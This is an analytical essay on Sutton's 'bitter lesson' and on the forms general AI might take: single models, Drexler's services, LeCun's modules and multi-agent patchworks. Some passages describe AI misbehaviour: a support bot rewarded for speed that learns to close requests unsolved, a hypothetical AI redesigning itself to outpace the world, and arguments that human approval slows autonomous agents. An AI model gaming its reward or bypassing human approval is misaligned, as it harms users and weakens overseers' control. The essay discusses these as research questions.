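3. Time spent on built-in knowledge is time not spent on general methods. It also tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra compute harder to use.
4. Breakthroughs therefore come from methods that keep improving with more compute, namely search and learning.

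Sutton concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other". He says they conflict in practice because researchers have limited time and become attached to the approach they have invested in. Adding a little knowledge to a system without making it harder to scale is consistent with his essay.

His closing advice is much stricter. He wants researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only methods that can discover them. The history he tells gives less support for this. Programs could learn better chess strategy than people had written by hand because the hand-written strategy was approximate, but they can't improve on the rotational symmetry of a molecule's energy, which is exact.

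### How long a designed advantage lasts

Suppose a designed system needs only a tenth of the compute that a general method needs for the same accuracy. If available compute grows by a factor of g each year, the general method will reach that accuracy after

t = ln 10 / ln g

years. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI trends, Juniewicz and You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a factor of 10 takes 2.5 years to make up and a factor of 100 takes 5.

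The compute available to a single project can grow much faster or more slowly than world sales. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), except OpenAI's, which comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to make up a factor of 10 | Years to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 | 11.5 |
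| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | about 4× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 1.4 | 2.9 |

A university group with a fixed budget gains only from cheaper chips, so it is in the first row. A company can also raise more money, take a larger share of the world's chips, or train for longer. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, which was still only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. But a company's compute can't grow faster than the world's supply forever. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a 20% share and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years. Longer training has a limit too. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around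 2027, beyond which extending them stops making economic sense.

Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling price of computation, but higher spending has recently contributed more to the growth in training compute. The compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 a year. If budgets stopped growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take around six years instead of a year and a half.

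The argument from cheaper computing also has a gap. The formula gives the time until the general method reaches the designed system's present accuracy, but by then the designed system can use more compute too. Suppose the loss is C^(−0.25) for the general method and (10C)^(−0.25) for the designed one. The designed system's loss is then 44% lower at every value of C, so cheaper computing alone will never reverse their order. The general method can overtake only if the designed system stops improving or cannot use the new compute, as Sutton claims in the second and third steps of his argument.

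A design that improves the scaling exponent does even better. Suppose two systems have the same loss at C = 1, and the loss then falls as C^(−0.20) for the general method and C^(−0.25) for the designed one. To match the designed system at 10^4 units of compute, the general method needs 10^5, or ten times as much. To match it at 10^8 units, the general method needs 10^10, or a hundred times as much. If both systems use the same compute, the general method falls further behind each year as compute grows. Few designs are known to improve the exponent. The experiments on force fields suggest that detailed geometry can, but the experiment on colliding objects found that symmetry made no clear difference to it.

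### The choice of examples

Learning or search did well in all four of Sutton's fields. Nielsen, a physicist and writer who calls himself an interested outsider, points to tasks that the essay leaves out. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. In factoring large integers, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips. One could exclude these tasks by defining "AI" as the tasks that hand-written programs do badly, but then it is hardly surprising that learning wins at AI. Language models now write a good deal of ordinary software, but a calculator program written by a model still adds numbers by fixed rules.

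Even the favourable examples are more mixed than they look in the essay. Deep Blue evaluated chess positions with about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. Nielsen quotes its developers' description of one feature, which gave a rook a bonus for being on a column without pawns in its way, and about half that bonus if the pawn in its way might capture an enemy pawn. The developers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the hardware of 1997, though he says he has no evidence for this.

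He also objects that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective without saying when they will be. A company choosing a design for the next five years needs to know whether the general method will win in three years or in thirty. The timing formula works only if someone has measured how much compute the design saves and knows how fast the project's own compute will grow.

Existing hardware also affects which methods win. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks benefited from graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to respond to pictures of cats. A year later, another group trained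 a network of about the same size on three machines with graphics processors. After 2013, an unchanged method that could not use those processors would have looked much worse compared with neural networks.

Equivariant networks face a milder form of this problem, because their many small operations leave parts of a processor idle. Hardware affects which networks succeed, and companies now design chips for the networks that already succeed. An engineer still has to use the chips on sale today, but this feedback makes the historical record weaker evidence about which methods are best in principle.

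### Brooks: the design is still there, and someone pays for it

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that learned systems need as much human ingenuity as before, only in different places. People design the network's architecture, choose the training method, and collect and label the data. One of his examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red in any light. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for the lighting, or collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn the correction. Brooks considers labelling the pictures just as much a way of building in knowledge.

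Later work has weakened Brooks's first example. He thought it pedantic to make a network learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, since convolution already builds this in, and he expected learning it to take many orders of magnitude more resources. The following year, vision transformers worked without most of that structure. Nottingham, in *The Bitter Lesson, six years on*, takes their success on very large training sets as proof that scale can replace such built-in assumptions. Brooks was right that this takes more resources, but the amount proved manageable, and other engineers could adapt the trained networks without repeating the original training.

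That kind of reuse is the best answer to his main objection. Suppose, hypothetically, that designing a system by hand takes 10 person-years for each task, while a general method takes 300 person-years to develop and then 1 for each task. For 20 tasks, hand design takes 200 person-years and the general method takes 320. The general method takes less work from 34 tasks on, and for 100 tasks it takes 400 person-years, compared with 1,000 for hand design. Much of the human effort in a transformer is reusable, since nearly the same architecture now processes speech, text, images and molecules, but labels for road signs can't be reused in this way.

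Brooks also wants to count the energy and money a solution requires. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts at the time, compared with 20 for a human brain, and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. He added that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. But the performance per dollar of AI chips, a different measure, has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, so the slowdown has not yet had the effect he feared. His point about who can afford the largest runs has become stronger.

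### Scarce data and unfamiliar cases

The physicist and machine-learning researcher Max Welling accepts much of Sutton's history but questions how far it extends. In *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019), he argues that learning from data does best when the task is narrow and examples are plentiful, or when a perfect simulator can produce them, as in Go. A hospital studying a rare disease may have a few hundred patients, and more compute doesn't produce more of them. Welling also argues that a system that must work outside its training conditions needs a model of how the data arise, because causes tend to stay the same when conditions change.

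A small experiment by Keivan (2026) illustrates the second problem. He trained a transformer with a million weights and a graph neural network with 60,000 to predict how a physical system moves. On new examples similar to the training examples, the transformer did more than twice as well. But when the motion began entirely within a plane, unlike in the training examples, the transformer wrongly predicted that the motion would leave the plane. Testing only on examples similar to the training ones would have missed this error. The experiment used one small transformer, so it doesn't show that a larger one trained on more varied examples would fail too.

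György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more general reason to expect such failures. Ordinary training, as György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, explain, minimises an average,

L(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, Z is an example drawn from some distribution, and ℓ is the loss on it. For tasks such as arithmetic or logical deduction, they want learners to minimise the worst loss on any valid input instead. A program that gets one sum in a million wrong has an average error of 0.000001, which looks excellent, but its worst-case error is 1. The paper proves that even for simple rules, an ordinary learner may need an enormous number of examples before it is right on every input, unless someone fits the learner and the examples to the task.

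This counts against the idea that more of the same training is always enough, but not against learning in general, since György and colleagues want better learning algorithms rather than hand-written rules. They acknowledge that newer models often fix older models' errors. Also, a system may not need to be right every time if a proof checker can reject its mistakes.

François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, questions what a win shows. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. A program that masters a new game in ten hours may score the same as one that needs ten thousand years of simulated play, but on this definition the first is far more intelligent. Since a developer with enough data can train a system to do well at almost any fixed task, a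 high score is weak evidence of how the system will handle a new one.

Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 75.7% on a hidden set and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. General methods therefore worked even on a test designed to resist them, as Sutton would expect. But the extra compute only roughly halved the errors, and people solve these puzzles using far less energy. Sutton is largely asking which systems will perform best and Chollet which ones learn efficiently, so their views conflict only where data or compute is scarce.

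In *Bias is the Absence of Data*, Yan proposes a compromise in which designers adjust the strength of built-in assumptions to the amount of data. He also reports a distinction from the late DeepMind researcher Felix Hill. Building in the most common pattern in a task is a mistake, because a network will learn it easily anyway, but assumptions that help a network learn or search stay useful longer. Yan's example is optical flow, the task of working out how each point in a video moves from one frame to the next. Older networks contained a large table that compared patches of the two frames by appearance, which became unnecessary with more data. A procedure that starts with a rough estimate and repeatedly improves it was still useful at scale.

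### Marcus and the case for hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that learning must be combined with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In one of his examples from the 1990s, a network learned to copy binary numbers from training examples that were all even, so they ended in 0. When he gave it an odd number, the network changed the final 1 to a 0. A person would usually infer the rule "the output is the same as the input", and a program with variables can state that rule in one line. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed hybrid systems that could learn from data and also apply such rules to any input.

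Marcus has also questioned whether AlphaZero started from nothing, since its developers built in the tree search. Sutton would not see this as an objection, because he counts search as a general method. The disagreement is partly about how to label methods. When a language model does a calculation by writing and running a short program, Marcus can point to the symbols in the program, while Sutton's supporters can reply that nobody wrote it by hand.

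The results support a weaker version of each position. Hybrids such as Stockfish and AlphaGeometry have beaten purer designs, but within these hybrids, learned parts have tended to take over tasks that people used to specify.

### Knowledge moved into the data: the weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether learning removes human knowledge or moves it elsewhere. Traditional forecasting models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for air flow, heat and moisture. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains none of those equations. It was trained on 39 years of weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute by repeating that step. It was more accurate than the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

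But the Centre had used a version of its physical model to produce the records. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so the Centre combines their observations with short forecasts, a process known as data assimilation. For a single temperature, the calculation is roughly

estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = v_f / (v_f + v_o),

where v_f and v_o are the variances of the errors in the forecast and the observation. Suppose the physical model predicts 14°C with an error variance of 1, and a satellite reads 16°C with an error variance of 3. Then K is 1/4, and the record says 14.5°C. Three quarters of the weight goes to the physical model. Where there is no observation at all, the record depends on the model and on corrections that it carries over from elsewhere.

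GraphCast therefore learned partly from the equations it replaced, and it needs an estimate of this kind to start every forecast. It could still beat the physical model because the records it learned from had been corrected using observations. Where the physical model regularly predicts too little rain, for example, a system can learn from the corrected records what happened next.

This dependence may not be permanent. In 2024 researchers at the European Centre described GraphDOP, a network that learns from observations instead of the reconstructed records, and reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead. If such systems catch up, the physical model will have been a temporary aid. At present, GraphCast's success is evidence that a network can replace the equations when making a forecast, but not that it could have reached the same accuracy if nobody had known them.

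Researchers in computer vision have a similar dispute about three-dimensional data. According to linwk20's *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, Vincent Sitzmann predicts that learning will replace even the explicit position and orientation of the camera. Brown IVL (2026), a vision laboratory at Brown University, objects that three-dimensional data are a measurement, not a human theory like a grammar, and that ordinary video contains too little information about contact for a robot to learn delicate handling. Building in a sensor does differ from building in a belief about what it will find, but a single dataset can contain both measurements and such beliefs, as the reconstructed weather records do.

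### Text and rewards

Language models depend more obviously on human knowledge. Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that this dependence is unavoidable when much of what a system has to model is human knowledge. Self-play can produce as many chess games as needed, but only people can say what a new slang word means or give a shop's opening hours. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge that researchers build into a program. It leaves open whether the training data may contain just as much, which Rogers calls a loophole.

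Developers also choose that data with particular tasks in mind. Rogers describes how they select training text by its effect on chosen benchmarks, and compares this with the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. Instead of writing a rule for each pattern, developers now supply hundreds of examples of it. Any choice of text will cover the common patterns, but rare ones remain a problem because nobody knows which are missing.

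Rogers goes too far, however, in dismissing text generated by other models because those models also learned from people. Generated examples can contain something new when they can be checked reliably. If a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a proof checker accepts three, those three may include a step that no person has written down. Her objection is much stronger for facts and usage, which no program can check without evidence from the world.

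People can also build their knowledge into a simulator or a reward. Learned driving planners no longer contain rules for choosing a path, but people wrote the penalties for collisions and discomfort and decided how the simulated cars behave. Unlike a rule, which prescribes what to do in a situation, a reward defines a good result and leaves the method open. Recognising a collision usually takes less knowledge than listing all the ways to avoid one.

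### Sutton's later view and the replies

In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was unsure whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected them to stop improving once they had used up the internet's text, and thought systems that learn from their own experience might then replace them. He agreed that one could always start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because people became locked into the first approach.

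Earlier that year, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, described the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, they predict that AI systems will rely less and less on data from people and gather their own by interacting with the world. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable results, such as a person's heart rate or exam marks, and user feedback to determine which results matter. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, notes that the proposal builds on AlphaProof. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

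Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepts part of the criticism but sees human text as a useful stage on the way to learning from experience. In a remark quoted by StationLM, he borrows OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels are not renewable, but using them did not lead civilisation to a dead end. The reasoning models of 2025 are evidence for Patel's view, since rewarding them for correct answers worked only because they had first learned from human text.

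The record of games is less clear. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games than AlphaGo Master did with them, which fits Sutton's warning, but a Go program that starts as a beginner can play a million games against itself and its mistakes do little harm. Rogers points out that if a company trained a customer service chatbot purely through experience, its customers would suffer from the errors. She also cites Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pre-training did, since people have to build the tasks and rewards. AlphaProof had unusually good experience to learn from, because each attempt was checked quickly and with certainty. An agent that gives health advice may wait months for a result that has several possible causes.

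### Which tasks give enough feedback

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, builds a theory on this difference. He argues that how much a model can learn depends less on its size than on what the task allows it to find out, and he sorts tasks into five levels of feedback.

| Feedback | What a learner can find out | Example | Effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because rival explanations produce identical observations | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop | Cannot help |
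| Adversarial | The answer, but it shifts in response to learning | Gaming a ranking algorithm | Unstable |
| Noisy | The answer, from many unreliable observations | Spam detection, image classification | Depends on the data |
| Indirect | That a wrong answer is wrong, but never that a right one is right | Testing a program | Improves without final confirmation |
| Direct | Whether each output is correct, at once and with certainty | Compiling a program, checking a formal proof | Predictable |

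Zhao's main example is computer code. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run, often reports which line contains an error and what is wrong with it. A model that learns by predicting an existing program of 500 tokens also gets a correct answer for each token, or 500 in total. If it instead writes the program itself and learns only whether the result passes, it gets at most one bit of information, and about 0.29 bits on average if it passes 5% of the time. Zhao uses this difference to explain why training on existing code has improved models more steadily than reinforcement learning alone, and why reasoning models combine the two.

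The levels help compare tasks, but they don't rank them by how well learning has done. Image classification is only in the middle of the table, but it was one of deep learning's first great successes because millions of labelled pictures made up for the noise. Code belongs in more than one row. Compiling shows that a program is well formed, and tests can show that it is wrong, but neither confirms that it does what the customer wanted. Zhao himself notes that real tasks often fall between levels.

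It is harder to tell whether general methods will win at many ordinary jobs than at coding. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Breunig (2025) observes that Sutton's examples have clear goals and are easy to represent as data. A chess program can be judged by whether it wins, however strange its play. A company that wants to automate its customer support has to define a good answer and record enough of its staff's work for a program to learn what leads to one. If the company rewards the program for closing requests quickly, the program may learn to close them unsolved, and more compute would make it better at doing so.

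## One trained model, many services or a designed set of parts: forecasts of general AI

Even if learning replaces everything people now program by hand, a general AI system could take several forms, because learned systems can also have separate parts. Researchers have made four main proposals.

| Proposal | Parts | What joins them | What training determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | A single network | Shared weights and internal vectors | Nearly everything, including any division of labour |
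| Many services | Systems with one limited task each | Further services that assign and coordinate tasks | How each service works, and much of the matching of tasks to services |
| Designed modules | Six modules with fixed roles | Vectors in one direction, error signals in the other | How most modules work, but not their roles |
| Many agents | Separately built agents with different skills and tools | Messages, common protocols and perhaps payments | Each agent's abilities |

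### The debate of 2008: a few insights or many parts

The disagreement is older than any of these proposals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, took place mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. "Foom" means a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

Hanson expected AI to develop as other technologies have. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. He thought competence in many fields would require a vast store of specific knowledge, which many teams would build piece by piece.

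Yudkowsky thought that a few very powerful insights into the design of minds were still undiscovered. In the resulting scenario, as Hanson describes it in *Debating Yudkowsky*, one team's AI gains an advantage from such an insight, uses it to find the next, and redesigns itself each time. It starts knowing almost nothing, and a few weeks later it knows more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson did not count the speed of computer chips as an insight of this kind, because every competing team has the chips too.

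The two views led to different predictions about Cyc, the hand-written store of everyday knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, lists Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc among the predictions that are easy to judge, and Cyc's record supports them. The transformer is a fairly simple design, so its success in many fields also favours him. But an untrained transformer contains no knowledge. Language models are useful because they have learned from an enormous amount of text by millions of people, which is much closer to Hanson's store of knowledge. Also, no AI has gone from almost no knowledge to more than everyone else's in a few weeks. A few general ideas turned out to be compatible with a great deal of accumulated content, which neither position makes obvious.

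If knowledge comes in separable pieces, teams should also gain by joining their systems. Developers do connect language models to image encoders, but they rarely connect one language model's internals to another's. One plausible reason, given in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, is that language models learn from such similar text that joining two adds little.

### One model for everything

In the simplest proposal, one network takes in text, images, sound and other data, and uses the same weights for every task. Designers don't assign parts of the network to particular tasks, and even in a mixture-of-experts model, training determines what the experts do. The main reason to build a system this way is that what the network learns from one task can help it with others.

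Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that one model could be trained to do many different tasks. He asked what inputs, outputs and objective could efficiently train a single system to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research. At the time, researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. He pointed out that children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely into the road, so a system trained only on roads would learn little about this behaviour. He concluded that a driving system should draw on a separate component trained in depth on human behaviour.

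Pre-training resolved much of this, because predicting the next token is a single objective that covers nearly every subject people write about. A model trained on text about playgrounds as well as roads can learn about children without a separate component. About four years after his report, Drexler reviewed it in an article also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that fitting broad abilities into one system would be needlessly complex.

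The same approach has since spread beyond language. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The model generates video, reconstructs real scenes from photographs, and simulates spaces for training robots. World Labs reports that it beats the best models built only for 3D reconstruction and keeps improving with more training compute.

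Atlas is still general only within one broad field. Products that act in the physical world also tend to combine several models. Waymo's cars, for example, use a vision-language model as one of three main parts. So far, single models have replaced many specialised systems within a field more convincingly than they have handled tasks from distant fields.

### Drexler's services

Drexler called his alternative "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a limited task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part, with limited time and computation. Some services develop new services, and others coordinate existing ones. The collection is general if it can provide any service someone asks for, including one that does not exist yet. Drexler did not object to end-to-end learning within a service.

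He suggested matching tasks to services by representing both as vectors. In an invented example, the first number measures how much a task depends on language and the second how much it depends on vision. A request to read a street sign in a photograph has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Its squared distance is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80 from a translator at (1, 0), 0.40 from an image classifier at (0, 1) and 0.02 from a text reader at (0.7, 0.7), so the request goes to the text reader. Real vectors would have many more numbers, but search methods in 2018 could find the 100 nearest vectors among more than 10 million in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a service that builds new ones.

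Drexler's main reasons concerned testing and control. Engineers can test a vision component by itself and reuse it in other products. Independent services can criticise one another's proposals. A finished translation service doesn't need the ability to develop AI, and because it stays the same, its developers can test it at length before release. Drexler also expected progress to speed up without any system rewriting itself, because services for AI research would improve later services. He admitted that the same services would make dangerous general agents easier to build.

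Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectual jobs well before any single system could do everything. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He also argued that many tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, to write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would pass such an impression to another that specialised in writing essays.

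Ngo objected to requiring that people specify each part's role, or even understand it, not to separate parts themselves. He expected roles and interfaces learned without that restriction to work better. He added that if many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system. Language models fit this prediction well. A coordinator that can combine other services to do any task is a further difficulty, because it needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to follow plans for a long time. It could therefore be much like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

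### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect systems that act by themselves to beat systems that only advise people. The first is speed. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the time for each decision, then making the rest of the process infinitely fast speeds up the whole by a factor of only

1 / h.

If h is 0.5, the process can never run more than twice as fast. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests where people teamed up with programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the person's errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

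Branwen's second reason is that acting helps a system learn and think. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem can get better answers from the same resources. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can do, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument from speed applies to Drexler's proposal only where a person has to approve each step, because his services can themselves be agents. The argument from learning applies more widely, but the history of language models supports only part of it. These models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text they did not choose, and only later improved by acting, through reinforcement learning and tool use.

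The products of late 2026 are consistent with both sides. The same general model can write software in one scaffold and answer customers in another, so users see separate services that run on one set of weights. Drexler's review describes this as general ability supporting specialised roles. He still sees no persuasive case for powerful unified agents, but he thinks that developers will probably build them anyway and that language models have made them easier to build than he expected.

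### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wanted to know why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours while a self-driving system needs millions of examples. His answer was that people already have a "world model", which lets them predict what will happen. Someone who has never driven on snow still expects it to be slippery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out his design for a machine that could do the same, with six modules:

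- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what will follow from possible actions.
- The cost module rates a state with one number. Part of it is fixed by people and covers such things as damage or broken rules. The other part, the critic, learns to predict that fixed cost in the future.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
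- Short-term memory stores current and predicted states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Every module is differentiable, so the system can use slopes to choose actions as well as to train weights. Suppose a car approaches a snowy bend at 12 metres per second, and the world model predicts that braking with strength b will reduce its speed to 12 − 2b. The cost is (speed − 8)² + b², where 8 is a safe speed and b² represents the danger of braking on snow. At b = 0, the cost is 16 and its slope with respect to b is −16, so the actor should brake harder. The cost is lowest at b = 1.6, where the speed is 8.8 and the cost is 3.2. The actor can find this value by following the slope back through the world model, without changing any weights.

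According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, all the modules except the actor and the fixed part of the cost are neural networks trained by gradient descent. But people decide what each module is for. LeCun also left open how to train the critic, how to use the memory, and how to build the configurator. The last of these is a serious gap in a proposal about general AI, because the configurator lets the system switch from one task to another.

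### What has come of LeCun's design

Most of the work since 2022 has gone into perception and the world model. LeCun proposed a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a vector representing the next scene instead of every pixel in it. A car's world model can then follow other cars and ignore the leaves on the trees. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. It could then control a robot arm, though none of its training data came from that arm. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that predicts pixels took about 4 minutes.

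A JEPA can cheat in training by giving every scene the same vector, which makes the next vector trivial to predict. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent this with the loss

‖predicted vector − actual vector‖² + λ × R.

Here R is a penalty that grows as the vectors depart from a bell-shaped spread in all directions, and λ sets its weight. If all the vectors were identical, the first term would be zero but the second would be large. The penalty let Maes and colleagues train the encoder and the predictor together from raw images. To choose actions, the system uses a hand-written search program that tries sequences of actions and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the vector of a goal image.

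In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several such models, another idea from LeCun's proposal. A step at each level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below, and the higher level's predictions become the lower level's goals. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. During training, the upper levels learned to keep the robot's position and discard the details of its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead.

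This division did not appear in every task. In tasks such as moving a cube, where everything changes at a similar speed, the upper levels discarded little. Adding a third level worsened performance on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. Zhang and colleagues also used recordings of real robots, but they compared the plans with the recordings and did not let H-JEPA control a robot.

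H-JEPA and LeWorldModel have no configurator and no fixed penalty for damage or broken rules. Their cost function measures only the distance to a goal. The modules LeCun separated are also starting to merge. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model, with a shared encoder, to both predict what will happen and propose actions.

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to develop world models at his own company, AMI, and considers language models a dead end. The Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are a dead end in general, but it doesn't show that they can learn to handle objects well, which is where robots remain weakest. AMI doesn't yet have a product to compare with language models. In September 2026, one of its vice presidents said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping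 a lot of secrets* (2026).

### General ability from many agents

General ability might also appear first in a group of agents, none of which is general by itself. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the first then writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

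Drexler's services are a clear forerunner of the patchwork, and Tomašev and colleagues cite them. The patchwork differs in that nobody has to plan it. Independent companies build agents for their own purposes, and common protocols let the agents find one another, exchange messages and pass on tasks. People may also take part, for example by doing physical work that an agent requests.

The main argument for this outcome is cost. Suppose a request costs 30 cents on a leading general model and 2 cents on a small specialised one. Sending 1,000 requests to the general model costs $300. If the small model can handle 900 of them, the total falls to $48. Tomašev and colleagues expect such savings to create a market of specialised agents, along with programs that route tasks. A group of agents can also work on more material than fits in one model's context window.

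But a group gains little if its members all know the same things. If five agents each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% if they always make the same mistakes. Agents built on similar language models are probably somewhere in between. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews evidence that groups of agents can outperform their members, and cites an experiment by Riedl and colleagues in which success required both a shared objective and different contributions from each member. Agents with similar models can still contribute different things if they have different tools or private data.

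Single agents have also improved. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. The best agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so there is less need to divide such work among specialist agents.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the largest success for a group of agents, fits more than one proposal. The agents that found it built on one another's results, as the patchwork proposal would suggest. But they were a collective of copies of one model, directed by people, rather than a market of specialists.

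### Whether abilities arrive together

A single training run can improve many abilities at once, though unevenly, if one model does everything. If general AI instead consists of services, abilities should arrive one at a time as developers build the services, and people would have more time to adapt to each new ability.

Separate parts do not guarantee gradual progress, however. Suppose ten agents each have one skill, and a job needs three different skills in a particular order. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 such sequences. The agents can carry out none of them without a coordinator, but with a good one they could immediately attempt all 720, although most would be useless. An eleventh agent would add another 270. Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork of agents could become general slowly as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. This change might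 also go unnoticed, because tests of individual agents would not reveal it. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields.

### Tracing a fault through the interface

Separate parts make faults easier to trace if engineers can read the messages between them. In the financial example, suppose a company's revenue rose from 100 to 120, but a footnote explains that 30 of the 120 came from selling a building. The third agent passes on only "revenue: 120", and the fourth reports growth of 20%, although revenue excluding the sale fell by 10%. An engineer who reads the message can see that it left out the footnote, so the fault lies with the third agent or with the format of its messages.

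This works because the message contains everything that the fourth agent used. Suppose instead that a part receives a readable message r and an internal vector v, and chooses its action from both:

action = f(r, v).

Two scenes might have the same message r, "van in the next lane, 10 metres ahead", but different vectors v, because the van's front wheels are turned in only one of them. If the car brakes only in that scene, r can't explain why. Engineers can test for this by keeping r fixed and changing v. If the action changes, the message leaves out something that affects it. They can also change r while keeping v fixed, and if the action never changes, the message doesn't affect what the car does.

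The pictures of H-JEPA's plans are a display in this sense. Zhang and colleagues trained separate decoders to turn the vectors into images for people. The planner uses only the vectors, so deleting the decoders would not change its actions. A picture that looks right is therefore weak evidence that the plan is right. The readable list of objects in Waymo's system is more useful because some of Waymo's checks use it, but the driving model also receives vectors.

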